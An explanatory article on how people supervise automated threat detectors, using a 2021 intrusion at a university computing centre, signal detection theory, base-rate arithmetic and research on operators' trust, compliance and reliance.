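# Human supervision of automated threat detection and monitoring systems

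## What a person does when supervising an automated detector

An automated threat detector combines a sensor with a rule for when the sensor's signal counts as a possible threat. Detectors make mistakes, so organisations usually have a person, called the operator, supervise them. The operator receives the detector's alerts or watches its display, and decides what to do.

People supervise automated detectors in many fields. In air defence, radars and their software detect and classify aircraft and missiles, and a crew decides whether to fire. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, examines this division of work. Missile-warning officers have minutes to judge satellite and radar reports of possible launches. Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags, sometimes with software that marks suspicious shapes. Computer-security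 analysts review alerts about unusual activity on an organisation's machines and networks. Some schools run software that searches camera footage for guns, and a person checks each match. Companies that offer AI models use automatic monitors to check customers' requests and the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), and staff review what the monitors flag.

Nobody in these jobs can inspect every bag, radar return or network connection unaided, so every operator has to trust the detector to some degree. When is that trust justified? And does operators' actual trust, meaning their attitude that the detector will do its job, rise and fall with how well it performs?

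### One intrusion, from sensor to action

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses four years of computer security alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, and reconstructs one break-in almost minute by minute.

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to one of the centre's servers through its PostgreSQL database, where one account had no password. By 03:44 the attacker had downloaded three files, at least one of them malicious, and had begun using the server to scan other organisations' machines, trying to connect to many of them to see which answered.

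The sensor was Zeek, a program that records the connections crossing a network. A detection rule compares these records with a description of something suspicious. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) explains that some systems use knowledge of what attacks look like, while others flag whatever departs from a baseline of normal traffic.

The rule also needs a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the verdict becomes "threat". Ordinary programs contact several machines within a few seconds, so a scanning rule has to specify how many contacts count as scanning. A threshold low enough to catch slow, careful attackers also flags a great deal of harmless traffic, and raising it to spare the analysts that traffic lets those attackers through. The captured server had tried 250 machines in five seconds, which exceeded the centre's threshold, whatever its exact value, and the first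 alert went out at 03:44.

The alert went to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews an organisation's computer-security alerts. The team had nine members and worked day and night, with fewer people on duty outside working hours. More alerts followed, most of them about attempts to log in to websites from the captured server. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off. By then the attack had set off 1,101 alerts, all but one of them about that server, on a network where the average machine produced 0.14 alerts in four hours. The evidence was conspicuous, but it took almost three and a half hours to reach someone who acted on it. The early hour probably contributed to the delay, as did the volume of alerts, since the centre's network monitoring produced 17,839 that day.

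With numbers like these, analysts have to triage alerts, sorting them by urgency and deciding which get a full investigation. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), a proposal for testing SOCs, calls it operationally impossible to investigate everything. The usual solution is a hierarchy. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, describes junior "Tier 1" analysts who class each alert as interesting or not and pass the interesting ones to more experienced colleagues. An analyst interviewed for *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) described a first line that cuts 300 alerts to five.

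Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it, and it is the last step before action. At Illinois, the analyst who spotted the attack could block the server immediately, so there were few steps between warning and action. Other parts of the response depended on other people. Outside vendors confirmed at about 08:10 that a downloaded file was malicious. The team closed off external access to the database program on certain other servers at around 18:00. Investigators needed a snapshot of the captured server for forensic work, which arrived on 23 December because producing it took help from other teams.

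The attacker was also scanning at least 35 machines inside the centre, and an automatic blocker stopped those scans before any analyst acted. The blocker and the analyst are both layers, meaning stages of detection or judgement that can catch another stage's error.

### The four outcomes

An event may or may not be a threat, and the detector may or may not flag it. The Illinois study includes an example of each of the four combinations.

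| | The detector raises an alert | The detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | Hit: the captured server scans 250 outside machines and an alert goes out | Miss: the attacker enters through the account without a password and no alert goes out |
| **Harmless event** | False alarm: another department runs a legitimate scanner without telling the SOC, and its scans raise alerts | Correct rejection: a researcher abroad logs in with a valid account and no alert goes out |

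The work is less tidy than the table. Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of them and failed attacks for 27%. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule matched the activity it was written to detect but the activity was legitimate, such as a security firm testing the network at the centre's request. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%, even with help from two of the centre's analysts, and some of those alerts may belong to attacks that nobody found.

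Whether an alert about a failed attack counts as a hit depends on what the organisation wants to know. The commercial SOC in Teuwen and Zambon's study reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded, so it treats most alerts about failed attempts as unnecessary work. A team that wanted to know who was probing its network would count the same alerts as hits. Any figure for a detector's accuracy, including its predictive value (the share of alerts that are real threats), depends on a choice like this, so two centres with identical software can report very different figures.

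### Four tasks that look like one

Engineers call this work supervisory control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* uses Sheridan and Johannsen's 1976 description, in which the human decides the goals, monitors whether operations are normal, and diagnoses and intervenes when they are not. A person supervising a detector therefore has four tasks: judging its alerts, noticing threats it missed, noticing when it has failed, and changing its settings or switching it off.

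The analyst spends most of the day judging alerts. Each alert gives the analyst a specific event to examine, and the analyst can pull up the logs around it and often reaches an answer.

When the detector misses a threat, no alert prompts the supervisor to check. Of the 11 successful attacks at Illinois between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert. Account owners discovered two of these, and other people or tools discovered the other two. An analyst who judged every network alert correctly could therefore have caught at most seven of the 11. The sample is tiny and comes from one unusually open research network, but the same kind of limit applies everywhere, because reviewing alerts cannot reveal an attack that produced none.

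Misses also get much less attention than false alarms. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or change detection rules. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised and 16 by its false alarms, while three named misses as a main concern. One of those three worked in incident response, where he had to deal with missed intrusions himself. The interviewers found barely any process for learning from misses, which is understandable when nobody knows they have happened. The SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied believed, from its dealings with customers, that it had reported every incident within its remit. Customer feedback is weak evidence of this, because an intruder quiet enough to escape the SOC may well escape the customer too. A team can get better evidence by planting its own attacks and counting how many it finds, which is the idea behind *SAIBERSOC*.

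The operator also has to judge whether the detector is working, which can be hard because a dead sensor and a quiet network look much the same. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a chapter on supervisory control, argues that an operator must estimate what state a system is in before deciding whether to intervene. More than 2.5 million of the Illinois alerts contained no information about an attack, and most of these reported failures in Zeek's own logging. The researchers classed them as benign triggers and noted that software could filter them out without manual inspection. This is a sensible way to clear the queue, but logging failures are also evidence about whether the detector is working, and the alert records for two of the 11 attacks were missing when the researchers looked for them.

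Rules, like sensors, can fail without anyone noticing. One of Vermeer's interviewees described testing new rules on the traffic of his firm's biggest customers and taking the absence of alerts as a sign that a rule was probably well written. A rule with a mistake that stops it from ever firing would pass the same test. A faulty rule can also raise too many alerts. At the same firm, a vendor's new rule treated every use of an old file-sharing protocol as malicious, though many companies still used the protocol legitimately. The flood of alerts "broke everything", and a colleague added that such floods can bring down the database the monitoring runs on.

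Changing a detector affects how it handles every later event, most of which the operator will never see. A change can improve detection. After an intruder used the Illinois machines to mine cryptocurrency without setting off an alert, the SOC wrote a rule for mining, which later caught an internal account doing the same thing. But analysts are often under pressure to reduce alerts instead. One told Vermeer and colleagues that his team switches off a rule that "doesn't let us sleep at night". Analysts may have little alternative when a rule comes from a vendor, because the next update overwrites any edits. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list blanket suppression among the habits analysts fall into when most alerts are worthless, and warn that it leaves blind spots a skilled attacker can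 use.

Skill at judging alerts is therefore weak evidence of skill at the other three tasks. Analysts judge thousands of alerts, but only for events the detector has already flagged, so this gives them no practice with the attacks it missed. Judging an alert correctly also doesn't show them how many real attacks would go unseen without the rule that produced it. Knowing the local network well helps with all four tasks. But a manager who measures analysts by how quickly and accurately they close alerts is measuring only one of them, and may be rewarding analysts for switching off the rules that make the other three possible.

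### Approving, intervening and reviewing

Operators also differ in when they get involved. Some must approve each action before the machine takes it, some can only intervene while the machine is acting, and others review the records afterwards. Legal definitions of oversight differ over which of these is enough. All three kinds of operator worked on the same attack on the night of the Illinois break-in.

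The captured server could not be cut off until an analyst approved it, which delayed action until 07:11. Requiring approval also means that an analyst can dismiss real threats by mistake, and *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) estimates the effect in a simulation. Its detectors flag 98.4% of threats and 14.3% of harmless events, and its analyst recognises 90% of the real threats among the alerts he checks. If he checks only 12% of the alerts and the system acts on the rest automatically, it acts on 97.1% of threats and 12.6% of harmless events. If he checks every alert, the system acts on only 0.7% of harmless events, but also on fewer real threats, 88.5%, because he dismisses a tenth of those the detectors flagged. The size of this loss depends on the assumed 90% recognition rate, but there would be some loss with any analyst who sometimes dismisses real threats.

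The automatic blocker, by contrast, acted within moments, and people could affect it only by writing its rules beforehand or stepping in later. Between December 2020 and July 2022 it dealt with 44.9% of the centre's alerts without a human decision, which still left about 13,800 a day for the analysts. The researchers classed nearly two in five of the alerts it handled as benign triggers. Blocking a security firm that is running a test may do little damage, but blocking paying customers does more. One government body in Vermeer's study gave up automatic blocking and kept only the alerts, partly because false alarms were stopping legitimate traffic. The power to intervene is also of little use without time to use it. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group listed time to engage with the system and alter its behaviour among its conditions for meaningful human control.

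Review comes too late to stop an attack, and it is slow. For the 28 Illinois attacks since 2016 with usable dates, the investigation took 53 days on average and 253 in one case. Review can still reveal what nobody noticed at the time. Yang and colleagues found in the connection logs that the database attacker had scanned the centre on five days about a month before the break-in. Each scan had raised an alert, but none had stood out enough for anyone to follow up. They also found that the most persistent attacker on the blocker's list, an address active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocker.

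## What an alert tells the operator

The scans that preceded the Illinois break-in all raised alerts, and so did thousands of harmless events in the same weeks. An alert is only evidence that a threat may be present. Its strength depends on how often the detector flags real threats, how often it flags harmless events, and how common threats are. Signal detection theory relates the detector's errors to its threshold and gives a rule for choosing it.

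### Signal, noise and sensitivity

A rule for detecting network scans might count the machines a computer contacts within a few seconds. Busy but harmless computers can have high counts, and careful attackers can have low ones, so a chart of how often each count occurs would have two overlapping humps, one for harmless computers (the noise) and one for attackers (the signal). A count in the overlap could come from either group.

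The threshold is a line across this chart, and the detector flags everything above it. The share of the signal hump above the line is the hit rate, and the share of the noise hump above it is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Both rates can improve at once only if a better sensor or measurement moves the humps further apart. The distance between them is the detector's sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that a hit rate alone mixes up sensitivity and the threshold. If a team catches fewer attacks this year than last, its analysts may have become worse at telling attacks from ordinary traffic, or they may have begun demanding stronger evidence. The false-alarm rate shows which happened, because it rises when sensitivity falls and drops when the threshold goes up.

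The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), uses both rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If both humps are bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the methods for calculating it. A detector that flags threats and harmless events equally often has a d′ of zero. A hit rate of 90% with 5% false alarms gives a d′ of 2.93, as does a hit rate of 95% with 10% false alarms, according to *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge. The second pair of rates reflects the same sensitivity with a more lenient threshold.

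Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the measure works equally well for a person, a machine or the two together. It therefore allows a fair comparison between a detector and the team built around it. They also note that standard signal detection theory treats every event as either signal or noise. A security team must therefore decide whether failed attacks count as threats before it can calculate d′.

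### Where the threshold should go

The best threshold depends on what each outcome is worth. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the expected value of a threshold as the average of the four outcomes, each weighted by how often it occurs. With p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

expected value = p × [H × value of a hit + (1 − H) × value of a miss] + (1 − p) × [F × value of a false alarm + (1 − F) × value of a correct rejection]

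Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few hits and a few false alarms. It is worth doing for as long as the extra hits gain more than the extra false alarms lose, and the best threshold is the point where the two balance. There,

signal height ÷ noise height = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The heights are those of the two curves at the threshold, and each cost is how much worse the error is than the correct response to the same event. The left side is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a threat is to produce a reading at the threshold than a harmless event is. If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the peak of the noise curve, where β is the right side of the equation.

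When threats are as common as harmless events and both errors are equally serious, β is 1 and the threshold belongs midway between the peaks. The threshold should rise as threats become rarer and fall as misses become more serious. In security, both effects are large and opposed, so intuition is a poor guide to setting the threshold.

Some detectors report the probability that an event is a threat. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) sets the threshold for escalating an alert at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. In the paper's simulation, which used fixed rules in place of human analysts, a rule that required 70% confidence missed more attacks than one that applied the 9% threshold to corrected probabilities.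 The formula needs no separate base rate because the probability already includes it. A detector tuned on test data full of attacks will therefore report probabilities that are much too high on a network where attacks are rare.

### From an alert to a probability

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are threats. It catches 99% of the threats and falsely flags 0.1% of the harmless events. These figures are generous. They give a d′ of about 5.4, whereas statisticians at UCLA regard anything above 2 as atypical, according to a note accompanying MRC CBU's table.

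On an average day the detector flags 19.8 threats and about 1,000 harmless events, which makes about 1,020 alerts. Only about 2% of them are real. Bayes' rule gives the same predictive value directly:

P(threat, given an alert) = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F] = (0.00002 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.019

The result surprises people because "99% of threats raise an alert" sounds much like "99% of alerts are threats". Confusing the two ignores how rare threats are, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

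An alert that is 98% likely to be false is still strong evidence of a threat. It raises the chance that this event is a threat from one in 50,000 to about one in 51. The detector has narrowed the search about a thousandfold, and the operator has to check the events that remain.

A detector's silence is much less trustworthy than it looks. Only about one unflagged event in five million is a threat, but even if the detector never flagged anything, about 99.998% of unflagged events would be harmless. Axelsson also notes that when threats are this rare, the chance that an unflagged event is harmless stays near 100% whatever the hit rate. An operator therefore can't use how often silence is correct to learn much of anything about how many threats the detector misses.

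A low predictive value does not show that someone has set the threshold badly, either. Suppose the organisation acts on every alert. Using the bell-curve formula, the same detector should have these settings:

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Best false-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Threats caught, of 20 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0009% | 9 | 17.4 | 65% |
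| 1,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 19.5 | 6% |
| 6,300 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.8 | 2% |

An organisation that sets its detector at 0.1% is treating one missed threat as being as bad as 6,300 false alarms. That ratio may be far too low for a missile warning and far too high for a nuisance scan. The exact figures depend on the bell curves holding in their extreme tails, where few organisations have enough data to check. But the general pattern doesn't depend on those figures. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that warnings are often mostly false even when very sensitive detectors operate at very strict thresholds.

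### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson used this arithmetic to argue that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what intrusion detection can achieve. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who probably had other duties too. Each day the site logged 1,000,000 records and had two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. That gives the same base rate as the example above, 20 in a million.

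Axelsson calculated that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. Lowering the hit rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, while raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it to 2%. The hit rate matters so little because there are at most two real alerts a day, whereas the false-alarm rate applies to almost everything that happens on the network.

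He then compared published test results with his target. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close, including the best of those built to recognise known attacks, but he doubted that the test traffic was varied enough to show how they would perform in real use. For the detectors that fell short, he expected between one alert in ten and one in 1,000 to be real.

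The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also depends on several empirical assumptions. One is that people cannot work with alerts that are mostly false. Axelsson had no computer security experiments to support this, and took his estimate of what operators would tolerate from research on power stations and factories. There is separate evidence on how people respond to many false alarms.

Axelsson also had to choose what to count as one event. He grouped his records in tens, which left 100,000 events a day, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate produced 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. The predictive value is the same either way, but one officer might get through 100 alerts and never 1,000. Real intrusions also involve more than one event. The captured server at Illinois set off about 1,100 alerts in a few hours, and an analyst who looked at machines instead of single alerts would have had a far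 easier decision. Axelsson acknowledged this difficulty and left it for later work.

Some alerts can be stronger evidence of a threat than others, which the argument also ignores. In the worked example, an event that only just crosses the threshold has about one chance in 6,300 of being a threat. An event that scores at the middle of the signal curve has about a 98% chance, and half of all threats score at least that high. An operator who sees the scores can start with the highest and find many of the threats quickly. But this works only if the chance of a threat really does rise with the score, and it doesn't help with a careful attacker whose activity scores low.

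Axelsson said that his base rate was a guess. A quarter of a century later, Ndichu and colleagues still treat the base-rate problem as a main cause of alert fatigue, and they cite the finding that 0.01% of alerts at Illinois came from successful attacks. That figure is a predictive value, so it supports Axelsson's conclusion more directly than his premise. His two attempts a day look far too low for a network that outsiders probe as often as they did the one at Illinois. They look far too high as a count of successful attacks, since Illinois had 11 in about four years, so his argument is strongest for a team that wants alerts only for successful intrusions.

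### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a person reviews all 1,020 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. About 18 real alerts and 50 false ones go forward. The share of alerts that are real rises from 2% to roughly 26%, and whoever acts on them handles 68 instead of 1,020.

However, the whole system now catches 89% of threats instead of 99%, because 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89. It misses about 11 threats every five days, up from one with the detector alone. As in the simulation of analyst approval described earlier, human review increases precision but also causes more threats to be missed.

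This reviewer removes about 950 false alarms a day but loses two threats, so adding the reviewer is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 480 times as bad as a false alarm. But a detector working alone at 0.1% suited an organisation for which a miss was 6,300 times as bad. An organisation that chose that threshold for the detector and then added this reviewer has based the two decisions on very different views of how bad a miss is.

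### The best threshold for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They modelled the automatic monitor and the human as two observers of noisy information, whose errors partly overlap because they receive some of the same information. Designers usually set the automatic monitor's threshold for the best balance of detections and false alarms from the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the monitor and human together.

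The worked example shows why. Each arrangement below passes about 50 false alarms a day to the people who act on them. The detector and the reviewer each have the same d′ throughout, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Alerts to review each day | Threats caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags 0.1% of harmless events; reviewer passes 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 1,020 | 17.8 |
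| Detector flags 0.005% of harmless events; no reviewer | 0 | 18.7 |
| Detector flags 0.02% of harmless events; reviewer passes 99% of real alerts and 25% of false ones | 220 | 19.2 |

The original arrangement is the worst of the three, even though it uses the most human labour. On these assumptions, raising the detector's threshold would remove as many false alarms as the reviewer does and miss fewer threats. The reviewer becomes valuable when the detector sends fewer alerts and the reviewer is more willing to treat each one as a real threat.

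A stricter detector is not always better. Suppose that the reviewer passes 90% of real threats and 5% of false alarms however many alerts arrive, that a miss is as harmful as 6,300 false alarms, and that reviewing takes no effort. The detector's false alarms then do little harm, since the reviewer stops 19 in 20. The best threshold is therefore lower, and the detector sends about 5,300 alerts a day, which catches one extra threat per week. But nobody could review 5,300 alerts as carefully as 1,020, so the reviewer's hit rate would probably fall and wipe out the gain. For this reason, Sorkin and Woods tied the detector's setting to the operator's workload and way of monitoring, and expected large improvements from adjusting it to suit them.

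Their result came from a mathematical model, but Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) looked for a related effect in people in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. They asked 47 participants to correct spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspect words, but sometimes flagged correct ones and missed errors. They varied the spell-checker's alerting threshold and the difficulty of the text, and measured each participant's own ability.

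No single threshold was best for everyone, because the better setting depended on the combination of the participant's ability and the passage's difficulty. On the easier passages, the more able participants made 30% fewer errors with the more sensitive setting. People's preferences did not reliably match the setting that helped them most, so letting operators choose their own threshold may not solve the problem. Spelling mistakes are much more common than intrusions and much less harmful, and the 30% figure doesn't show how a security team would perform. Gadala and colleagues expect the right rule to differ between applications and recommend testing each tool with its own users.

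### What context adds

The arithmetic so far assumes that the operator sees only the alert. In practice, operators also know which servers hold valuable data, which departments run unusual software and who is on holiday. Bayes' rule can take this knowledge into account. Suppose the operator knows that the flagged machine belongs to a group where one event in 500 is a threat, instead of one in 50,000. The same alert from the same detector is then 66% likely to be real.

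The benign triggers at Illinois suggest that this knowledge matters in practice. A reviewer often can't tell from network traffic whether someone had permission to send it, but can find out from a colleague or an email. With that information, the reviewer might dismiss far more than 95% of the false alarms without missing any more threats.

Context helps most when it differs from what the detector has already used. The worked example assumed that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the detector's. If the reviewer only rereads the log lines that triggered the rule, the harmless events that the software flagged will tend to look like attacks to the reviewer too, and the review will remove fewer than 95% of the false alarms. Having more evidence also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, which compares human-machine teams with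 models of how well they could combine their evidence, starts from the finding that people often disregard an imperfect aid even when its advice would help. Some alerts can't be explained even with context, as happened at Illinois.

Even a perfect reviewer in the worked example would catch only 19.8 of the 20 threats, because the rest raise no alert.

To find out how good its reviewers' judgement is, a team would need to check more than a few closed alerts. The reviewer in the example dismisses about 950 alerts a day, two of which are real. A supervisor who re-examined 100 of those dismissals at random would find no mistake about four times in five, and might reasonably conclude that the reviewer never dismisses a real threat.

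## Trust, reliance and compliance

Few operators work out probabilities like these during a shift. They act on how much they trust the detector, which comes from experience, training and what colleagues tell them. Psychologists have studied how this trust forms, how closely it matches the detector's actual performance and how it affects what operators do.

### What trust is

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust matters to an analyst supervising a threat detector because the analyst cannot check every connection personally and has something to lose if the detector misses an attack.

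Some researchers define trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See instead treat trust as an attitude, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. An analyst might believe that the detector caught the last three intrusions, trust it for that reason, decide not to check the raw logs, and then not check them. Any step can fail to lead to the next. For example, an analyst who trusts an alert completely may still not act on it because forty others are waiting.

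A detector's trustworthiness is how well it actually does its job. It can change without the operator's trust changing, and vice versa. For example, an overnight fault might halve the detector's hit rate without changing the morning shift's trust in it.

Obedience is also distinct from trust. If a centre's rules require analysts to escalate every alert about a certain server, an analyst who thinks those alerts are worthless will escalate them anyway, and their records will look the same as those of a colleague who believes every alert. A manager can therefore infer trust from the records only where the rules leave analysts a choice.

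When operators do have a choice, they also consider how well they could do the job themselves. Lee and See describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people running a simulated plant tended to take manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low. When their self-confidence was low, they tended to leave the automatic controller running. People can get this comparison quite wrong. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, although the aid was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. An experienced analyst who ignores a detector may trust it a good deal but trust their own judgement more.

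### Matching trust to the detector

Calibration is the match between an analyst's trust and the detector's capability, an idea that goes back to Muir in 1987. In the worked example, about 2% of alerts were real. An analyst who expects about one alert in 50 to be real is well calibrated, while one who expects half to be real trusts the alerts too much. Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrated something different, the detector's probabilities. This corrects the scores, but the analyst may still trust them too much or too little.

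Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with performance. Suppose a centre runs three detection rules whose alerts are real 2%, 30% and 90% of the time. An analyst who guesses 35%, 40% and 45% is about right on average but has poor resolution. They will spend too long on alerts from the worst rule and doubt the best one.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Software that marks shapes in X-ray images might detect guns well but explosives poorly. A screener with high functional specificity would trust it for guns but search for explosives unaided. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time, so a guard with high temporal specificity trusts a camera system less while there is fog.

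People can manage the functional kind, at least in simple settings. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that a fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller, but not in similar ones that worked independently. Adjusting over time was harder. Trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually, and it did not return fully to its old level when reliability improved. Lee and See note that a first-order equation describes this lag. In its simplest form,

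dT/dt = (P − T) ÷ τ

T is the operator's trust, P is the trust that the observed performance would justify, and τ is a time constant. If τ is one week and a detector visibly breaks down on Monday, the operator will still have 37% of the excess trust, T − P, the following Monday. An equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much Lee and Moray's participants relied on the automation. However, it leaves out some important factors, such as how predictable a fault is. In other experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, probably because operators can learn to work around a constant fault.

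Lee and See list three sources of operators' trust in a detector: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. Operators can often judge a new system only by its purpose, and in one experiment a written description was enough to produce high initial trust. Knowing how a detector works can help an operator predict where it will fail. But Chowdhury and Tanvir cite evidence that explanations can also make people trust a model whose predictions are unreliable.

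Poor calibration leads to two kinds of mistake, which Parasuraman and Riley named in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't, and disuse is rejecting automation that would help. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of the automation.

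Riley's experiments, summarised in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), may show both misuse and disuse. Students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to an automatic aid. Only 35% of them used the aid under normal conditions, and 50% did when the workload was high. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout a period when it was failing. The pilots' behaviour looks like misuse. The students' behaviour is harder to classify, because refusing the aid is disuse only if the aid is better at the task than the person working alone. The aid was right 90% of the time in some conditions and 50% in others, and 50% is no better than guessing between the two categories.

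### Alerts and silence

An operator can trust a detector's alerts and distrust its silence, or the reverse. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as no alert comes. An analyst who opens an investigation because of an alert is complying. One who leaves the logs alone because the screen is empty is relying. Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely for any use of automation, but the narrower meaning is more useful for detectors. It gives four ways for trust to go wrong:

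| | Trust is too high | Trust is too low |
|---|---|---|
| **An alert arrives** | The operator acts on a false alarm without checking | The operator dismisses a real threat or responds late |
| **No alert arrives** | The operator overlooks a threat the detector missed | The operator spends time on checks that weren't needed |

Meyer argued that false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. In the worked example, with 20 threats in 1,000,000 events, doubling the detector's false-alarm rate lowers the share of alerts that are real from 2% to 1%, but an unflagged event still has only about one chance in five million of being a threat. A sensible operator would act on alerts less readily but worry no more than before about unflagged events. If the hit rate instead falls from 99% to 50%, an unflagged event becomes about 50 times as likely to be a threat, so the operator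 has more reason to check unflagged events.

The separation isn't perfect, because the fall in the hit rate also cuts the predictive value of an alert to 1%. There are fewer real alerts among the same number of false ones. More misses would leave the predictive value unchanged only if the detector never raised a false alarm.

### When false alarms damage both

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are independent in practice. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge and pressing a key if its reading left a permitted range. The researchers designed the gauge so that checking it took mental arithmetic as well as a glance. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

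One group had no help. The others had an automatic aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them whether the aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect aid was right in 60% of trials. Both had a d′ of about 1.4 by the formula given earlier, after the usual adjustment for perfect scores, so they differed only in their thresholds.

| Group | Failures the aid flagged, of 40 | False alarms, of 40 normal trials | Participants' d′ | Seconds to respond to failures the aid flagged |
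|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 (comparable trials) |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Compliance followed Meyer's prediction. Misses did not measurably reduce it, since people with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as people with the perfect one. People with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond. They accepted 93% of its true alarms and mistakenly accepted 35% of its false ones, so they seem to have checked the gauge before answering.

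Reliance did not follow the prediction. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, but they apparently kept looking at it. In the seconds before any alert or failure, their average joystick error was 243 on the researchers' scale, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and no more than 131 for the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. But when Dixon and colleagues looked only at normal trials in which the aid stayed silent, the false-alarm group still did clearly worse than the group with the perfect aid. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had reported a similar pattern in eye movements, with false alarms drawing pilots' attention to the raw instruments and away from their other tasks.

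The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were also worse at detecting failures than those with no aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the detector as generally error-prone and stop judging its alerts and its silence separately, which would be a failure of functional specificity. However, this group also heard 72 alerts, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the miss-prone one, so the interruptions may explain some of their poor performance. The researchers inferred trust from behaviour, so they couldn't separate these explanations. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether misses also reduce compliance.

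Threats appeared in half the experiment's trials, far more often than in real monitoring. Also unlike in real work, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the participant's answer was right. Everyone therefore found out about the aid's misses within half a minute, and those with the miss-prone aid learned to catch 95% of them.

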